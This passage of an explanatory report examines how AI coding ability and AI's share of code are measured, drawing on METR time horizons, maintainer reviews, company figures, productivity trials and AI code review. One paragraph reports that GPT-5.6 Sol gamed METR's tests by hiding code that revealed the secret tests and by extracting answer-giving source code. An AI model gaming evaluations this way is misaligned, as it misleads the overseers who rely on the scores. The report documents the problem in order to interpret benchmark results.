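No single benchmark has taken SWE-bench's place in late 2026. Top scores on Terminal-Bench, in which agents complete tasks by typing commands into a terminal, are also close to the maximum. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 88.8% on version 2.1 in the summer, according to the training company Enterprise DNA, and OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since. The research group Epoch AI combines several software engineering benchmarks into one index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score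 of 167 on this index and GPT-6 Astra 164. Such an index can still rank models after scores on some of its benchmarks have neared the maximum, but a three-point lead is weak evidence of what either model can do for a programmer.

### Measuring tasks by how long people need

The evaluator METR introduced a measure that is easier to interpret, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

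METR gives its tasks to human experts and records their times, then has an agent attempt each task six times. It fits a curve to the results that can be written like this, where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

```
chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)
```

If *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *h* is eight hours and *b* is 1, the model would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour ones. Someone who needs an agent to be right four times out of five would therefore have to limit this one to tasks of about two hours, much shorter than its headline figure of eight.

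The horizon has grown very fast:

| Model | Published | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026, since corrected | about 12 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 hours to over 270 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The last figure comes from METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as reported in the press. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that also puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. This fits the table, since going from 50 minutes to 40 hours takes between five and six doublings, and the two publications are 20 months apart. But METR changed its set of tasks between them, so the rows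 are not strictly comparable. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months for the years since 2019, so progress has sped up.

A 40-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take human experts, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with this horizon can't necessarily do a week of any programmer's work. The human experts had about five years' experience on average but were new to each task, and someone who knows the code might need far less time. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score.

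An agent's success depends on more than the length of the task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who gives an agent the same kind of task every day may therefore see a success rate far above or below the agent's average.

Statisticians have questioned the formula's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two and 30 minutes of human time and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth was easier than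 it looked, but this doesn't apply to the growth from hours to days.

The human times are uncertain too. METR averages only the successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. If all the human times were off by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of ten hours could really be four or 23. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much better established than any one model's horizon.

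The test is least reliable on long tasks. The version METR introduced in January 2026 had 228 tasks, only 31 of which took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). Once a model solves most of those, its score depends on a few results and on small choices in the analysis. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but hardly affected those of older models. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the November update added longer tasks.

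Cheating can distort the results far more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model before it. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours (with a margin of error from 13 hours to more than a year) if it left them out. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

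People also need to read the runs in less extreme cases. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes. Qi and colleagues had found the same kind of problem in GenProg's results, but GenProg found the gaps in its tests only by chance, whereas a capable agent can search for them deliberately.

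For the November update, METR also gave models work that no program can mark, asking them to design new tests of AI ability. Its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Neither result is specifically about fixing bugs, but both suggest that scores from automatic marking overstate how well agents do when a person has to accept the work.

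### Would the maintainers merge it?

METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 bug-fix patches by AI agents as if they were ordinary pull requests. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

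The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, which shows how much reviewers differ, or how much standards change over time. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted has an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points lower than their benchmark scores.

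The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- The patch did not fix the problem, or the fix had bugs of its own.
- It broke other code in the project.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two are failures of the tests as much as of the agents, since the tests let these patches through. Tests don't measure the third. A patch with three copies of the same calculation can pass every test, but the maintainers will have to keep all three consistent for years.

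Newer models mostly failed in less serious ways. Claude 4 Opus produced only slightly more acceptable patches than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected patches passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly on quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models. Benchmark scores also seemed to rise faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, by about 10 percentage points a year. That finding is shaky because the difference largely disappears if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

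The changes in the study were also small, with human patches altering about 17 lines on average. METR staff had earlier reviewed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's work on 18 larger tasks, for which the human solutions averaged over 500 lines. The model passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its solutions was ready to merge.

Today's agents would probably do better, since even the newest model in the study is more than a year old. The agents also had only one attempt and never received the reviewer's comments, which made their task harder than it would be in most real projects. Human contributors rarely get everything right at the first attempt either, but they read the comments and submit a better version. An agent can use such comments just as it uses a compiler's error message.

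## How much code machines now write

AI agents opened more than 40% of the pull requests on the code-hosting platform GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, though maintainers reject many of the agents' requests. Google puts AI's share of its new code at 75%, and Anthropic puts its own above 90%. Some outside counts of public code put the share at about 5%, or even below 1%. Most of these figures can all be right because they measure different things.

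### Figures from GitHub, Google and Anthropic

The 40% figure comes from GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026), the company's yearly report on platform activity. Agents opened 110 million pull requests in September, about six times as many as in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). GitHub counts a pull request as an agent's if it can detect that an agent wrote the first draft, however much a person changed it afterwards.

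The September figure for agents also includes pull requests that nobody merged. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) gives an average of 3.5 million merged pull requests a day for the year to 30 September, or about 107 million a month. Agents alone opened about as many in September as everyone merged in an average month.

Going by the same numbers, other pull requests increased too, from about 90 million in March to as many as 165 million in September. Agents' share rose because their pull requests increased faster. Some of those other pull requests may also come from agents that GitHub failed to detect, so GitHub treats the 40% as a minimum.

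Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers. The share was 50% the previous autumn, according to Google (2026). Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reports that it was about 25% in October 2024.

Anthropic's figure, which is higher than Google's, comes from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and the average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the filing never defines a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The filing also doesn't specify how much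 of the code was used without human editing.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had publicly estimated 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, reports that in January Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while a spokesperson said 70% to 90%.

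### Surveys of other companies

Developers elsewhere report much lower shares. In DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026), developers at more than 500 organisations estimated that AI had written an average of 27.4% of their merged code in the first quarter of 2026, up from 22% the quarter before. DX had expected a larger rise because models had improved so much at the end of 2025, and suspects most teams had not yet changed how they work. The survey came before activity on GitHub picked up around June, so the share is probably higher now.

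DX averages the developers' percentages, which gives every developer the same weight. Suppose AI wrote 10 of the 100 lines one developer merged and 810 of the 900 lines another merged. The average of their percentages is 50%, but AI wrote 82% of their combined code. If the developers who use AI most also merge the most code, DX's average will be well below AI's share of all the code.

Other surveys used looser definitions and got higher numbers. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) describes a survey by Sonar, in which 979 people estimated that AI had "generated or significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That wording can include code that a person wrote with AI's help, and everyone in the survey had used AI at work. In a survey for the software company New Relic, 67% of 200 American managers estimated that AI generated or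 significantly refactored between 51% and 75% of their organisation's weekly code. These managers worked at larger companies that already used AI for software development.

### Traces in public code

Outsiders can count AI-written code only if the tool that wrote it leaves a trace. Agents often put their name on a commit, which is a saved set of changes with a description and an author. Completion tools, which suggest the next few lines as a programmer types, leave no such label.

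*A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) searched for labels declaring AI involvement in commits to 5,682 GitHub repositories that hold some of the most widely used open-source packages. The share of commits with such a label rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. It was 4.13% for the first half of 2026. Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk had found less than 1% for the same period, but he looked at fifteen large projects and counted two kinds of label, while the paper counted four.

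Counting only bot accounts also gives a low figure. Star History's *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* found that they made 5–7% of pushes (uploads of one or more commits) in early 2026. That count excludes AI-written code that developers upload under their own names. A study in *Science*, which Nolan cites, estimated that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions on GitHub that came from the United States. Python functions and commits are different units, but a gap this large suggests that labels miss a great deal of AI-written code.

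The measured share of agent work is higher in public pull requests than in commits, but it is unstable. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found signs of an agent on 32.5% of the pull requests in its sample in late September. By the end of October, Amplifying put the share at 21%. Agents are unlikely to have lost a third of their share in five weeks, so the sample or the detection method may explain much of the drop.

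| Source | Period | Unit | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, securities filing | September 2026 | code contributions, undefined | over 90% |
| Anthropic, earlier figure | May 2026 | merged lines | over 80% |
| Google | April 2026 | new code approved by engineers | 75% |
| Sonar's survey | 2025 | contributed code, including code AI assisted with | 42% |
| GitHub | September 2026 | pull requests that a detected agent started | over 40% |
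| DX | early 2026 | merged code, by developers' own estimates | 27.4% |
| *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* | July 2026 | commits that declare AI involvement | 5.32% |

### Three shares from one week of work

Suppose the web shop's programmer has an agent move all the shop's tests to a new testing library. The agent does this in one commit and one pull request. The programmer also makes four small changes that week, saving the work often and accepting a completion tool's suggestions for half the lines.

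| Work | Pull requests | Commits | Merged lines | Lines by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent moves the tests | 1 | 1 | 800 | 800 |
| Programmer makes four changes | 4 | 19 | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 5 | 20 | 1,000 | 900 |

AI wrote 90% of the merged lines but started only 20% of the pull requests. Searching the shop's commits for AI labels would give a figure of 5%, because the completions weren't labeled. If the agent had split its work into ten pull requests, AI's share of pull requests would have been 71% with the same code. If the programmer had discarded a first attempt by the agent, those lines would count as generated but not as merged.

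Even the number of commits on GitHub depends on which commits are counted. Rojas reports 34.3 billion for the year to September 2026, up from 12.9 billion the year before. Anthropic puts the total for 2025 at roughly one billion. The earlier of Rojas's two years overlaps with 2025 by nine months, so the counts must cover different sets of commits.

People also drop qualifications when they repeat these figures. In April 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, according to Jacobs. Nolan's article gives this as about 30% of the code at Microsoft. *RSI Is the New AGI* notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the share at OpenAI was similar to Anthropic's, but he was counting code that models were "authoring or co-authoring". By that measure, a line that a person and a model wrote together would count in full.

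Companies also have reasons to prefer a high number. Anthropic and Google sell the models they are describing, and their engineers can use new ones early. Meta set some of its teams a target for the first half of 2026 of having 65% of engineers use AI to write more than 75% of the code they commit. Such a target gives engineers a reason to use AI where it isn't needed and to overestimate its share.

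### Why lines are a poor measure

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The average for the next quarter was over 45 times, according to the securities filing. Better models may explain part of the jump, but a few very large projects can raise an average without changing the typical engineer's output. If 100 engineers each merge 100 lines a day, they merge 600,000 lines in a quarter of 60 working days. Adding one port the size of Bun's, about 780,000 lines, would more than double their average.

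If an engineer's output rose to 45 times its 2024 level and Claude wrote 90% of it, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times everything an engineer produced in 2024. People who mostly direct and review Claude's work are unlikely to be typing several times as much code as before. Anthropic's explanation of its 80% figure suggests that some of the remainder is code that other programs generated automatically, and some is Claude's work that the company's records missed.

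Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in lines "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". In March 2026, it asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and the company expects the real gain was somewhat lower. The poll and the line count cover different groups and slightly different periods, but lines seem to have grown at least twice as much as output.

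One reason may be that models write more code than a task needs. Nolan cites AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's assessment that they overcomplicate code and leave unused parts behind. Maintainers in METR's review also faulted some agents' patches for being too long. If an agent copies a shop's price calculation into three files, it adds three times as many lines as a programmer who writes it once, and the code is worse. If it adds 500 lines on Monday and deletes them on Friday, a count of lines added still includes those 500, although the program has not grown.

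The programming language can matter even more. Bun grew by about 46% in the port from Zig to Rust, while Codex CLI shrank by about 94% in Wang and Sengupta's translation from Rust to Python. Judged by code size, an agent that did the first translation would look far more productive than one that did the second.

### Share of code and share of labour

Before coding agents, developers spent between 10% and 20% of the working week writing code. If the share was 15% and AI now writes 90% of the code, AI has directly taken over at most 13.5% of the week's work, and developers have to spend part of that time instructing it and reviewing its output.

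The share of code can also understate what agents do. An agent may spend an hour searching a program for the cause of a bug and then fix it by adding a single equals sign. That fix adds less to a count of lines than automatically reformatting one file.

Much machine-written code also replaces no human work. If a programmer still writes 100 lines a week and an agent adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share is 90% but the programmer has saved no time. When an engineer's output is 45 times its 2024 volume, only about one line in 45 can replace a line the engineer would have written at the old rate.

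The additional code may still be valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs use its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without Claude, so the four years are not labour the company saved.

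### Counting what compilers write

None of these figures includes the machine code that compilers produce. In the earlier example of the shop's discount, ten lines of Java became two hundred machine instructions, or 20 per line. At that rate, 1,000 lines of source code become 20,000 instructions, and the machines' share of the combined 21,000 lines and instructions would be:

| Source lines written by people | AI's share of the source code | Machines' share of source and machine code |
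|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 95.2% |
| 250 | 75% | 98.8% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.5% |

The exact percentages depend on the language and the compiler. Fortran averaged seven instructions per statement in 1958, which would make the first row 87.5%. Counting only the instructions that the processor runs would make all three rows 100%. By the combined count, going from no AI-written code to Anthropic's level adds only about four percentage points, because the compiler already wrote nearly everything.

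## What is left to people, and how it limits output

Programmers stayed busy even though compilers were already generating most of the code that processors ran. In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) explained this by dividing software's difficulties into accidental and essential ones, and concluded that better tools could remove only the accidental ones.

### Accidental and essential difficulty

Brooks used "accidental difficulties" to mean those that come from the tools used to write a program, such as an awkward language or a slow computer. Essential difficulties lie in working out what the program must do: which data, rules and steps it needs and how they fit together.

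In the web shop, deciding whether an order of exactly €50 earns the discount is an essential difficulty, and knowing that "at least" is written `>=` in Java is an accidental one. A programmer resolves both by typing the same two characters, which is one reason surveys of working time cannot separate the two kinds of difficulty.

Brooks argued that the great advances of the past had all removed accidental difficulties. High-level languages freed programmers from thinking about registers. Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, spared them long waits that made them forget what they had been doing. But such gains are limited. For example, once a computer responds within about a tenth of a second, people don't notice further improvement.

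He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. Removing every accidental difficulty would do so only if those difficulties took up more than nine tenths of all effort, which he doubted. He had no measurements to support this, and wrote only that he believed the conceptual work by then took most of the time. But he expected many smaller innovations to add up to a tenfold gain eventually.

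That decade ended in 1996, so today's AI cannot prove the prediction wrong. It could still undermine Brooks's reasoning, which he also applied to artificial intelligence. He wrote that the hard thing about building software was "deciding what to say, not saying it".

### Whether AI reaches the essential part

The best case against Brooks today starts from his own description of essential difficulty, much of which is difficulty in understanding. Software has few repeated parts, so a newcomer has a lot to learn, which is why Brooks called staff turnover a disaster. Before changing the shop's program, an agent can search all of it for every place that computes a price. Software must also conform to other people's arbitrary rules, such as a tax law or a bank's payment interface. These rules are tedious for a programmer to learn, but they are mostly written down, and a language model can read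 them.

AI also helps developers build quick prototypes, as Brooks recommended. He thought clients could not completely specify a modern program until they had tried some versions of it. If each version takes a month, the shop owner will try one or two. An agent might build the discount with and without shipping in a morning, and the owner can place a test order in each.

Brooks was also too pessimistic about automatic programming. He thought it worked only in fields such as sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem and experts have explicit rules for choosing a method. He found it hard to imagine how it could extend to ordinary software. Language models now generate ordinary software without such rules.

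His argument is stronger for decisions. An agent can learn from the code what the shop does and from the law what it must do, but the owner's wishes may not be in either. A model can guess what most owners want, but someone has to notice when this owner wants something else. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote working programs for about twice as many problems as it wrote acceptable formal specifications for. The port of Bun from Zig to Rust went quickly partly because the old program already defined nearly everything the new one should do.

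### Amdahl's law

Brooks's nine-tenths rule is a case of Amdahl's law, applied to people's work. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits the gain from adding processors.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, 30 of them spent coding. If coding becomes ten times as fast, it takes 3 hours and the whole job takes 73, which makes the job 100 / 73 = 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 70 hours would remain, so faster coding alone can't make the job more than 100 / 70 = 1.43 times as fast.

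More generally, let *p* be the share of the work that a tool speeds up and *s* the factor by which it does so. The rest still takes 1 − *p* of the original time, and the faster part takes *p* / *s*:

```
speed-up = 1 / ((1 - p) + p / s)
```

As *s* grows, *p* / *s* shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1 / (1 − *p*). That limit is ten when *p* is 0.9, which is Brooks's nine tenths.

The table applies the formula to the example and to the working day that Meyer and colleagues recorded at Microsoft before coding agents:

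| Work that becomes faster | Share of all work | Speed-up if ten times as fast | Speed-up if it took no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding at Microsoft | 17% | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| Coding in the example | 30% | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| Coding, bug fixing and testing at Microsoft | 39% | 1.54 | 1.64 |
| Brooks's threshold | 90% | 5.26 | 10 |

The formula is also a way to check claims. The median estimate among Anthropic's research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much. If their mix of work stayed the same, AI would have to speed up at least three quarters of it, far more than the share that is coding.

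But the mix of work may change. When coding takes little effort, people take on jobs that consist mostly of coding, such as porting a program to another language, and those jobs can speed up enormously. The formula doesn't measure how much those jobs are worth.

It also assumes that the remaining work takes as long as before. If the machine-written code in the example needs 10 extra hours of review, the job takes 83 hours and the speed-up falls from 1.37 to 1.20. With 27 extra hours, the gain disappears.

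A team can do even worse if some people write code and others review it. Suppose programmers submit ten pull requests a week, which is as many as the reviewers can handle. If agents raise the number to 13, the reviewers still approve only ten. After ten weeks, 30 pull requests are waiting and the team has released nothing extra.

### METR's productivity trials

These calculations assume that AI makes coding faster. METR tested this in early 2025 and found the opposite. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 developers. The developers listed real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For nearly all of the 246 tasks, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code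 editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had forecast savings of almost 40%.

Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, longer code or extra pull requests could not count as a gain. The reported times also included the time spent on corrections that reviewers requested. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. They warned that many of these were specific to the study's setting, where experienced developers worked on large projects they knew well.

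The slowdown measured in the trial is out of date, since agents have replaced the tools it tested, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason to be careful with surveys. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools improved over that year, so developers may have started comparing their current work with their work a few months earlier instead of with working unaided.

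METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Negative numbers mean that AI saved time:

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
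| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out the possibility that AI made no difference. METR still thinks AI probably sped these developers up, and by more than the estimates show, because many no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

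Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Five take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI, and the other five take two hours each either way. AI would cut the total from 110 hours to 20. If the developer submits only the second five to a trial, the trial will show no effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to take part. One developer completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR considered assigning each developer to work either with or without AI on all tasks, instead of deciding task by task. Developers would then be less likely to pick and choose tasks, but even more of them might drop out. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without them, which a fair comparison requires.

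### What happened at 718 firms

Records of ordinary work avoid this problem because nobody has to give up a tool. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million events, such as code changes, finished tasks and meetings, at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026.

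The method, called staggered difference-in-differences, uses the fact that firms adopted AI tools at different times. Suppose one firm adopts coding agents in January and its pull requests rise from 100 to 130 a week. Over the same months, a firm that has not yet adopted them goes from 100 to 110. The method attributes 20 of the 30 extra pull requests to the agents, because the other 10 would presumably have come without them. Chen and Stratton made such comparisons across all the firms and adoption dates.

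The result depends on the assumption that the firms would otherwise have followed the same trend. Chen and Stratton argue that adoption dates depend largely on how long a firm takes to complete security checks, legal approval and pilots. If firms that were about to grow completed these steps faster, the estimates are too high.

| Measure | After adopting assistants | After adopting agents |
|---|---|---|
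| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | small increase, not significant | small increase, not significant |

The assistants here only suggest code, unlike the agents. Chen and Stratton measured output by counting tasks marked as resolved in Jira, a system for tracking work, and larger groups of tasks that make up a whole project or feature. For agents, they ruled out an increase in output of more than 12%. To check whether firms had moved on to bigger tasks, they also used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average.

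Chen and Stratton attribute the gap between code and output to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

But review may not explain the whole gap. If coding takes up 15% to 30% of the work and becomes 1.3 times as fast, Amdahl's law predicts only 4% to 7% more output, even if review gets no harder. Their data are compatible with an increase of that size. The longer reviews are separate evidence that the remaining work has grown, which would reduce the gain further.

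The estimates describe whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools, and Chen and Stratton think this is why they are lower than most others. The data also end before agents' activity on GitHub surged in the summer of 2026. Another study, of more than 100,000 developers, found a much wider gap, with the latest tools producing 741% more lines of code but only 20% more software releases (Quartz, 2026). In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood also blames human bottlenecks after the coding stage, but adds that researchers expect better AI to relieve them.

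### The work that remains

The shop's owner first has to decide whether to offer a discount. Free delivery might attract more customers, or the money might be better spent on advertising. An agent can analyse past sales and recommend one of these options, but the owner will bear the loss if the recommendation is wrong.

Someone then has to settle what the request means. Brooks considered this the hardest part of building software and the hardest to correct later. In the refund example, the owner could reasonably want to return either €27 or €24 for the same item. Brooks wrote that even "make it work like the old system" is too simple an instruction, because clients never want exactly that.

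Decisions about architecture, which is how a program is divided into main parts and how those parts share data, matter much later. Suppose a shop's program applies a discount and stores only the total of each order. The discount works and every test passes. Two years later, the owner wants to refund single items at the price the customer paid, but the old orders don't contain it. An agent can suggest storing more, but it cannot store everything, and choosing what to keep means guessing how the business will develop.

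People also answer for failures. If an online shop charges a thousand customers twice, an agent may find the cause and write the fix, but a person has to decide whether to close the checkout in the meantime and how to compensate the customers. Customers will bring their claims to the company, so it has a reason to want an employee to understand and approve code changes.

Faster coding does not necessarily leave engineers more time for this work. Enthusiasts expect AI to free engineers for creative and complex tasks, while critics say firms simply demand more code. Chen and Stratton answer the title question of their paper, *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, with "Maybe Not". In Atlassian's survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

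### AI code review

People also still review code, but tools are doing a growing share of this work. Smith (2026), in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck*, describes the queue of pull requests as the new constraint on development and reports that Anthropic launched a set of code review agents in November. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that Copilot accounts for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub.

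Tests alone cannot replace review, because they tend to err by accepting inadequate patches. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers would have rejected about half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. It also checked a small sample for the opposite mistake and found only one problem out of 27 where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

In October 2026, GitHub released *ReviewBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI reviewers. It consists of 219 proposed changes from open-source projects, according to Pogorelec's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026). With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs. The best arrangement with a single model caught 61.3%.

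GitHub used these results to design three levels of review for Copilot:

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reviewers | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Filter for false alarms | vote among the reviewers | another AI reviewer | another AI reviewer |
| Share of issues caught, by GitHub's estimate | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Median time | about 4 minutes | about 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

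Voting among reviewers takes little work, but it can discard a real bug that only one of them noticed. An extra reviewer can instead check a warning against the rest of the program. In one case, a reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing, and Copilot dropped the warning because another file already handled missing products.

Each added reviewer catches fewer new issues. Eight reviewers that each caught 30% of the issues would together catch 94% if their misses were independent. Max caught 67%, so its reviewers probably often miss the same issues, although its filter may also remove some correct findings. GitHub tested Max only on reviews inside GitHub and Microsoft, so the comparison with the other levels is rough.

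GitHub sells the tool it tested, which is common in this field. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) remark in *CodeReviewBench* that every vendor that publishes such a benchmark wins its own. They measured how developers responded to comments from 18 tools in more than 500,000 public pull requests. Precision is the share of a tool's comments that developers acted on, and recall is the share of problems fixed after the review that the tool had pointed out. The best precision was about 76% and the best recall about 50%, but no tool achieved both. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies that sell review tools it ranks.

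Developers may ignore good advice, so Zhang and colleagues also had experts assess 150 comments. The experts judged that 61% identified real issues, and the tools they rated highly mostly also did well when judged by developers' actions.

In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), Pereira, Sinha and colleagues traced bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified back to the pull requests that had introduced the bugs, then gave those pull requests to AI reviewers. The best systems found about a third of the 174 bugs and nearly half of the most severe ones. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8%, although 78% of its comments were useful, so a developer who judged it by its comments would have greatly overestimated how many bugs it caught.

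| Source | Problems to find | Best share found |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's tests of Copilot | issues in current changes, as GitHub estimated them | 67% |
| Zhang and colleagues | problems that developers fixed after the review | 50% |
| Pereira and colleagues | bugs that projects had merged and fixed later | about 33% |

The lowest figure comes from the hardest test, since these bugs had already got past whatever checks the projects had. Finding a third of them would have been a real improvement. The models were also older than those GitHub tested. Because the bugs are public, some may have been in the models' training data. Pereira and colleagues advise teams to use AI to assist human reviewers, not to decide alone what to merge.

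Many teams may already rely on AI review more than that. More than half of the merged pull requests that Zhang and colleagues collected had no human comment or further change after the AI's review. Some of these pull requests probably needed nothing more, and people may have read others without commenting, but some developers may not have looked at all. In 2025, the number of pull requests on GitHub grew by 23% and the number of review comments by only 0.35%.

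AI reviewers also do worst on the large changes that agents can now generate. Zhang and colleagues measured their performance with a score that combines precision and recall. It was almost 28 percentage points lower for changes of 1,000 lines or more than for changes of at most 50 lines, mainly because the tools found a smaller share of the problems. A team can ask its agents to submit smaller changes, but somebody has to make sure the pieces work together.

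### Skill

Reviewing a change well takes much the same knowledge as writing it, and programmers have mostly learned it by writing and debugging code. A beginner who spends an afternoon looking for a wrong comparison in the code for the shop's discount may remember to test an order of exactly €50 next time. If an agent finds the mistake in a minute, the shop saves an afternoon of work, but the beginner may learn nothing from it.

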